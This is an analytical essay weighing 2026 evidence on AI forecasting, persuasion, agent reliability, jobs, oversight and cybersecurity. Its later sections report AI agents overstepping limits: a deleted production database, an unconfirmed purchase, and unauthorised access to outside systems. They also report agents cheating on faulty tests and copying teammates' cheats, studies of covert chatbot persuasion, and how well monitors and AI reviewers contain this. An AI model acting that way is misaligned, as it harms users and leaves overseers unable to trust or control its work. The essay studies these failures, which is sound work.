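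*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, offers some evidence on how much forecasting can still improve. It discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and 6% more accurate for film revenues. Alexander objects that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their games unpredictable. In the sports data, markets beat a coin toss by only 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions.

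Alexander thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, but even then the practical gain might be modest. He roughly estimates that when a prediction market gives a 50% probability to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average have said between 54% and 62%. Even an improvement at the low end of that range would be very valuable to a trader, though a voter might hardly notice it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a lead would be "meaningful".

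### AI against the best forecasters

Metaculus runs the most direct contest. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same for the ten best bots, and compares the two teams on identical questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Many bots search the news, ask several AI models for a forecast and combine the results. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

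| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals clearly beat the AI team across 93 questions. In spring 2026, both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found an even smaller gap in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would almost always produce a gap at least that large.

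The professionals have more of an advantage when judged individually. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The type of question may also matter. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are the usual forms for election questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

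ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. Its questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and from prediction platforms. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress. The institute extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026.

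In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. This matters more than success on dataset questions, because market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

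However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare their scores with AI scores on entirely different questions by adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* likens this to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

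Good Judgment has also published evidence that AI's leads can be brief. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved. At the time, the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was about 0.039 and the best AI's was 0.059. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that the benchmark tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually do well by chance.

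Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters can see the market's price. According to *The copier line*, a re-analysis of the benchmark, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore rank highly by copying the price. The Metaculus contest is better evidence for parity because both teams are current and answer the same questions.

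In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season, AI bots compete against individual people. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, but on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares these tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring tournament.

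### Has the forecasting prediction failed?

The prediction still holds, because AI has not shown that it can beat a team of trained people. It has weaker support for individuals, since six of the ten professionals ranked below at least one bot in the summer. But individual rankings from one season depend partly on luck, and the prediction's wording emphasizes teams. The questions also go far beyond geopolitics to include business, science and sport.

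In July, Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and said he had found no decisive refutation of it. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about other skills, but if it keeps improving, people should expect it to do the same at those skills. He thought the answer would start to become clear within a year and should be decisive within two. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus results support "equal" much better than "beat". The bot team's gain between spring and summer was too small to show whether progress had plateaued or was continuing.

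Some AI forecasters make large profits, but this doesn't refute the prediction either. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander attributes such results partly to speed and diligence. A person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, while an AI can place hundreds of bets a week. An AI forecast that Alexander ordered took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about performance rather than price, but forecasts this cheap could change how organisations make decisions even if they never become more accurate than the best human ones.

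It is less clear whether forecasters who use AI should count as human. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Metaculus's professionals may therefore have had considerable help from AI in 2026, while the superforecasters of 2024 had only much weaker systems available. None of these contests compares the same people's performance with and without AI. The prediction can hardly turn out wrong if AI-assisted people count as human, but if they don't, AI may already be ahead of unassisted people.

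### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

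The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers were professional charity fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's additional effect |
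|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. In the main analysis, none of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

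The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

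This result is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few real-world tasks resemble chess. In written persuasion, the AI pulled ahead because people were limited by how fast they could read, think and type. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Simple tools, such as a file of prepared paragraphs, might have narrowed the gap. People might also do better in speech, where an AI can't deliver 300 words in a second.

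Both effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

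### Persuasion in everyday use

These experiments paid people to have a persuasive conversation that they might never have had otherwise. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The researchers built their own chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

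Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. The researchers also treated answers to a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as votes in a referendum. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

One reason for the difference was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never saw an argument about basic income. Rarity was only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among those whose chatbot did argue its side. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

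Participants with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would risk losing more of them. But Velez and colleagues only gave the model written instructions, and a company could also train it to be more persuasive. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election.

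The covert result fits the normal technology thesis well. An AI that can out-argue a debating champion still has to get people to listen, and people seldom want to discuss politics with AI in ordinary use. This limits AI's influence on society, but it isn't evidence that people are as persuasive as AI once a conversation starts.

### Is a donation against one's own interest?

The persuasion prediction rests on the broader idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. AI's victory over the debaters shows that this idea is false for written conversations between strangers. The victory does not contradict the prediction's exact wording, because changing one's mind about a policy is not an action and need not go against one's interests.

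The donation experiment comes closer to the prediction's wording, because participants gave up real money. If self-interest means keeping one's money, AI meaningfully outperformed trained professionals and the prediction failed. But someone who cares about children may think a donation is worth the money. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the earlier study with a £20 bonus applies even more strongly to £1. Still, ordinary generosity cannot explain why the AI raised so much more than experienced fundraisers for the same charity. The experiment shows that AI is better at getting people to make a small sacrifice they may well approve of, but not that it could talk them into a large one they would regret.

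In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved people who had supported basic income by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for those who had opposed it. Some of the supporters would presumably have gained from $1,500 a month, so the chatbot may have weakened their support for a policy that would have made them richer. But the experiment was not designed to identify who would gain, it had no human persuaders for comparison, and participants gave up no money by changing their survey answers.

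The prediction about self-interest is therefore too loosely worded to judge. A fair test would have to define a person's interest in advance, perhaps as a choice they would still endorse a month later, and put much more than £1 at stake. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment in which an AI tries to persuade people to give up their savings, so the evidence may have to come from real frauds, where it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed.

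## Are agents reliable enough to work unattended?

By late 2026, agents could work for days on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and some kinds of programming. They were not yet dependable enough to do varied, high-stakes work without a person checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor count this gap between capability and reliability among the main speed limits on AI, so how quickly it closes matters to both views.

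### What an accuracy score leaves out

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described an agent that is 70% accurate. It might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks and always fail on the rest. A company could then learn which tasks suit the agent and give it only those. But if the agent had a 30% chance of failing at any task, the company could not safely hand over any of them. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguishes between these two cases.

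Long jobs make unreliability worse, because one failed step can ruin the whole job. If the steps succeed or fail independently, then

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a ten-step job about 60% of the time. To finish 95% of such jobs, it would have to succeed at 99.5% of steps, and it would still finish only 61% of hundred-step jobs. To finish the same share of jobs when they are ten times longer, an agent needs an error rate about ten times lower.

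Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, apply this formula to an agent that buys supplies for a business. The agent has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about custom orders, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes all six only 53% of the time. Ding and Wang attribute much of this failure to the agent's environment. Commercial websites shuffle their search results, personalise their rankings and respond at unpredictable speeds, which people tolerate but which can cause an agent to fail.

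Ding and Wang think it would be easier to rebuild these websites for agents than to build agents that can cope with anything. They work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces and has a commercial interest in the idea. If they are right, businesses will have to reorganise before agents become dependable, as they had to for the electric motor. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of external speed limits.

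The formula understates the success rate of agents that notice their mistakes and try again. If an agent can retry each failed step once and notices every failure, its success rate on the ten-step job rises from 60% to about 98%. If it notices only half of its failures, the rate rises to 77%. An agent that detects its failures can therefore be far more useful than its error rate suggests, provided that its mistakes are reversible, since retrying does not recover money paid to the wrong supplier.

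### Two attempts to measure reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics. They borrowed their approach from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation, where American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

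| Dimension | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Does it cope with tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions? | Most models coped with the first two, but rewording still caused many to fail |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | Confidence became more realistic on average, but was not reliably better at separating successes from failures |
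| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Recent models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant with access to the web and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They kept only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier study had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that the researchers had set to fail.

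Accuracy rose sharply over those two years, but Narayanan said in his talk that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can solve a problem in several ways and does not always use the same one.

These results depend on an unusual definition of reliability. To measure consistency, the team gives each task a score of

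(2 × success rate − 1)²

and averages the scores. Of the two agents that are 70% accurate, the one that always succeeds or always fails at a given task scores 1, and the one that fails at random scores 0.16. This captures Narayanan's distinction well. But an agent that always fails at a task also scores 1. If a better model then succeeds at that task 70% of the time, the score falls to 0.16, although the agent has become much more useful.

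The team separated reliability from capability to find out whether an agent's behaviour is repeatable. Agents may therefore have failed less often in 2026 than in 2024, even though their measured reliability grew slowly. In addition, most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with tool failures and new data formats, so that part of the overall score had little room to rise.

The newest models in this study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no longer the best by November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested their successors on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, had each of 18 models answer every question six times. They then calculated how often a model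 would answer a question correctly four times out of four, and how often it would do so for all four variants in a group, which takes 16 correct answers.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups. The table shows four of the 18 models. Its fourth column shows how often each model would have been right four times out of four if it had failed at random, with the same chance of failure on every question.

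| Model | Right on one try | Right four times out of four | The same, if failures were random | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 22.3% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did almost as well over four tries as over one, so nearly all its errors were on questions it repeatedly got wrong. In Narayanan's example, this is the more manageable kind of failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with accuracy close to 70%, falls between his two cases.

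Repeatable failures help a company only if it can predict which tasks an agent will fail. That was difficult on this exam, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-identical variants. When one of the better models failed any question in a group of four variants, it usually failed only one. A company that tested an agent on last month's invoices might never come across the one layout that the agent can't handle.

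The exam includes only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, which makes it harder for models. It also includes only groups whose original question at least three out of four people had solved, which favours people. Even so, individuals answered just 91% of those questions correctly, less than the best models did on a single try. People do not meet the standard of 16 correct answers either. Organisations cope with human error by having colleagues check each other's work, but an unattended agent works without such checks.

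Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra fell short on 16.6% of the groups and GPT-6.2 Astra on 7.6%. For Claude Fable, the figure fell from 50.3% in version 5.1 to 26.3% in version 5.2. Both companies roughly halved these failures within a few months, which gives some support to Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that reliability might improve quickly across many tasks once AI acquires one or two missing abilities. More thinking also helped. Gemini 4 Carbon got 63% of the groups entirely right at low effort and 81% at high effort, so customers can gain some reliability by using more computing power.

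But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and each question needed only a single reply. An agent that plans a wedding has to deal with suppliers, changing prices and a couple who change their minds over several months. Neither study tested a job like that, so neither shows that anyone has built the dependable agent that would change Narayanan's mind. Tests of long, messy tasks would be better evidence, and in April Narayanan and Kapoor helped launch CRUX, a project for such tests.

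### Who supervises the agents?

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI assistants despite their errors because a person reviews the code. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a good assistant, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself.

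Narayanan said in July that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running automatically. A coding agent can work on a bank's software if an engineer checks its work. It can run by itself if mistakes would do little harm. Software that runs by itself where mistakes would do serious harm has to be built for one purpose, as traditional software is.

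AI agents and chatbots have already failed in use at several companies and public bodies. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses advice that would have broken the law if they had followed it. Narayanan says that many companies that rushed to automate their processes with agents are now discovering the limits, costs and legal liabilities.

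Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call incidents of this kind "man bites dog" stories, which spread because they are unusual and teach others to be careful. This may be true, but the publicity an incident gets is weak evidence of how common such incidents are. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem and describe the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use as one of the most critical gaps in the data on AI.

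The figures they cite are indirect. In a Harvard Business Review survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. An analyst at the research firm Forrester asks companies preparing such layoffs whether they have a mature AI application ready to do the work, and says that nine times out of ten they don't. Agents have therefore rarely replaced large groups of staff. But a company could let agents run all night without dismissing anyone, so these figures don't measure how many agents work unattended or for how long.

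SWE-chat is a collection of conversations between coding agents and open-source developers who agreed to have them logged. Only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved work, and the rest was thrown away or rewritten. Developers asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. Those who accepted an agent's code without reviewing it, a practice known as vibe coding, introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working without AI. These volunteers may not be typical, but most of them evidently did not leave their agents unattended.

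### What agents have done in software

Two projects in 2026 show how much agents can do when conditions suit them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The code was for Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

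Results across the profession have been far more modest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 GitHub developers cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, found that AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

They explain the difference with the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A team first decides what to build, then writes the code, and finally tests the product, connects it to other systems and takes responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer, but the other two still depend on people who understand the code and the business. In their view, writing code was never the bottleneck. Studies from before coding agents found that it took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, and Narayanan estimates that the middle layer takes about a third.

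A standard formula shows how much this limits the gain:

output = 1 ÷ (share of other work + share of coding ÷ speed-up in coding)

If coding were one third of the work and became eight times faster, output would rise by about 41%. If coding took no time, output would rise by 50%. The observed 30% is not far below these figures. The match is rough, because agents may write longer code than people and releases differ in size, but it is what we would expect if deciding and delivering are the bottleneck.

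The same formula explains why the Bun and Copilot rewrites went so quickly. In a rewrite, the old program already defines most of what the new one should do, and engineers can compare how the two versions behave. Nearly all the remaining work is in the middle layer, which AI speeds up most.

But the Bun project also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people need a deep understanding of code to be accountable for it. The project covered nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could read closely, so automatic checks must have replaced much of that understanding. It may take years to learn whether code that nobody has read closely is harder to maintain.

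### Engineers' jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor look at employment to test whether AI replaces programmers once it can write their code. Software is a good test case because coding agents have spread there very quickly and few regulations limit their use.

The press linked several layoffs in 2026 to AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI with a new way of working. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist who resigned reported "very limited gains in productivity". Snap blamed AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, but its chief executive denied that AI was the reason.

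Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Companies may have reasons not to report AI's role, so the true number could be higher. But that would mean some executives who publicly attribute layoffs to AI are telling the state something different.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because firms that need fewer people can hire fewer instead of laying anyone off. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have expected without AI. If that continued for three years, there would be about 9% fewer software engineering jobs than expected. The study leaves out the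 self-employed, and some of the missing employees may have started their own businesses.

This effect is real and larger than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests, but far smaller than the collapse one might expect from the share of code written by AI. They think demand for engineers could rise, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. Individual engineers may still suffer. Willison (2026) quotes findings from a retreat on the future of the profession held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, where participants worried most about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals they now need. No organisation had worked out how to retrain them.

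### Are the bottlenecks temporary?

Critics can reply that this is a passing stage. Agents that write software as well as people do are very recent, so employers may not have had time to respond. AI may also learn to decide and deliver, as it learned to write code. theahura's argument about the new jobs that AI creates also implies that AI will take over supervising agents if it becomes better at it than people. Others argue that companies will stop paying people to supervise AI because it costs too much.

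Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will move on to harder decisions. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use it to decide equally well, so the advantage lies in harder decisions that still need people. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. Their answer works as long as there is always a harder decision that people make better than AI. With strong AGI there would, by definition, be no such decision, so the argument cannot show that the bottleneck would remain.

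They also write that the two outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than limited capability, but the evidence on decisions suggests that capability matters a good deal. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts judged how well leading models handled decisions that European executives face. Even the best models solved barely half of the easiest ones. These results explain why people still make such decisions, but better models could improve the results.

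Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with the critics about the final layer. They accept that teams might one day release critical software without fully testing and understanding it, but say this would be reckless now because AI is so unreliable. If that is the obstacle, it will shrink as reliability improves. They argue that society could still choose to keep people accountable through liability law, regulation and professional norms. That recommendation may well be wise, but it does not show that the bottleneck will last if companies find it profitable to remove it.

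The data so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present but don't settle what will happen next. If the critics are right, the number of releases should begin to catch up with the growth in code.

### Can people keep agents under control?

Supervision is also the basis of the safety half of the normal technology thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the lifting and concentrates on controlling it. Controlling agents is hard, and they note that the developer Simon Willison is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from supervising them.

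AI companies face the problem on a larger scale, since they use their newest agents internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of its models doing catastrophic harm because of misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It argues in part that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that tests have missed, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder forms of misalignment, but considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so for the severe form. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

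In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave METR a worse impression of the company's monitoring than the published evidence did.

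The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more access for a later review, which covered the automation of AI research and so falls under the question of self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay safe by controlling AI, whatever its capabilities and goals. But METR judged that the risk in mid-2026 was low mostly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and that this protection weakens with every more capable model. The absence of a catastrophe so far is what we would expect under either view, so it is poor evidence that control works and no evidence that it fails.

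A safeguard can fail through ordinary human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

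Controlling a group of agents poses a further problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents to find out whether they pick up cheating from one another. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by breaking its instructions, so an honest agent had to either submit correct code that failed or report the fault.

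In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. 94% of agents cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, though this effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over.

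The results undermine a common safety method, which is to use several unreliable parts and assume they will not all fail together. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time and work independently, all three will cheat in about 0.03% of cases. If the second and third can see the first one's accepted cheat and copy it at the rate Vaid found, the figure rises to about 6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for control include having more trusted AI systems supervise less trusted ones, and Vaid tested something similar. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats still cheated. The reviewer filtered finished work very well but did much less to change how the agents behaved, which matters more in jobs where an agent's actions take effect before anyone reviews them.

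Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. This matches Vaid's result for Claude but isn't evidence about the models that did cheat. Vaid also mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so neither company's models reliably avoid cheating.

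Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked less well if they came after a cheat had been marked as accepted in the shared record. In that case 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had not been labelled. A company that relies on agents to correct each other therefore has to make sure that its automatic checks do not approve the first cheat.

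## Has AI tilted cybersecurity toward attackers?

By late 2026, AI was helping attackers more than defenders, though this may last only until organisations fix their older weaknesses. When Cotra and Narayanan debated in April 2025, Narayanan thought cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place". He saw no sign that attackers were gaining ground as AI capabilities increased. If he had, he would have considered where to slow down.

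Cotra argued that misuse of AI is likely to cause trouble before AI changes the wider economy much, because regulation and caution slow its helpful uses but do not restrain criminals.

### Why either side might gain

The usual argument for an attacker's advantage is that a large organisation has many points an intruder can probe, and only one of them has to be weak. If there are *n* points, and each independently has a probability *p* of containing a usable flaw, then

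chance of at least one way in = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Small risks add up. In an illustrative case with 1,000 points and a 0.1% probability at each, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63%.

But defenders can scan their systems too, as Narayanan pointed out. If they find and fix nine flaws out of ten before an attacker arrives, the chance that the attacker finds a way in falls to about 10%. Layers of defence also help. Suppose the defenders fix nothing, but an intruder who gets in must pass three more layers, each of which stops half of the intruders who reach it. The chance of a full breach is then 8% instead of 63%. However, AI may also help intruders get past these layers. If each layer stops only a fifth of those who reach it, the chance rises to 32%.

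Both sides can use AI, so much depends on who can put it to work faster. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers can for now, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He argues that an attack either works or fails, and automated tools handle such a clear signal well. In his view, defenders often have no clear sign of success. They also act on live systems, where a faulty update can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it.

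Narayanan thinks the same limits apply to AI in general, but in cybersecurity they hold back defenders much more than attackers, who lose little when an attempt fails. The normal technology thesis is therefore a reason to expect attackers to benefit first.

In its 2024 annual review, the NCSC expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. By July 2026 it was warning that the most advanced AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers, as Futurescot reported. In its 2026 review, the NCSC looks further ahead and concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can define acceptable behaviour. But it adds that this advantage "is not a given" and requires investment (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

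### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it called a leap in hacking ability. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also gave them up to $100 million in credits so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

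The head start was short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Narayanan had told Cotra that holding capabilities back can make society more fragile. He said defenders can gradually build an "immune system" if weak models spread first, but a sudden encounter with a very strong model would be much harder to handle.

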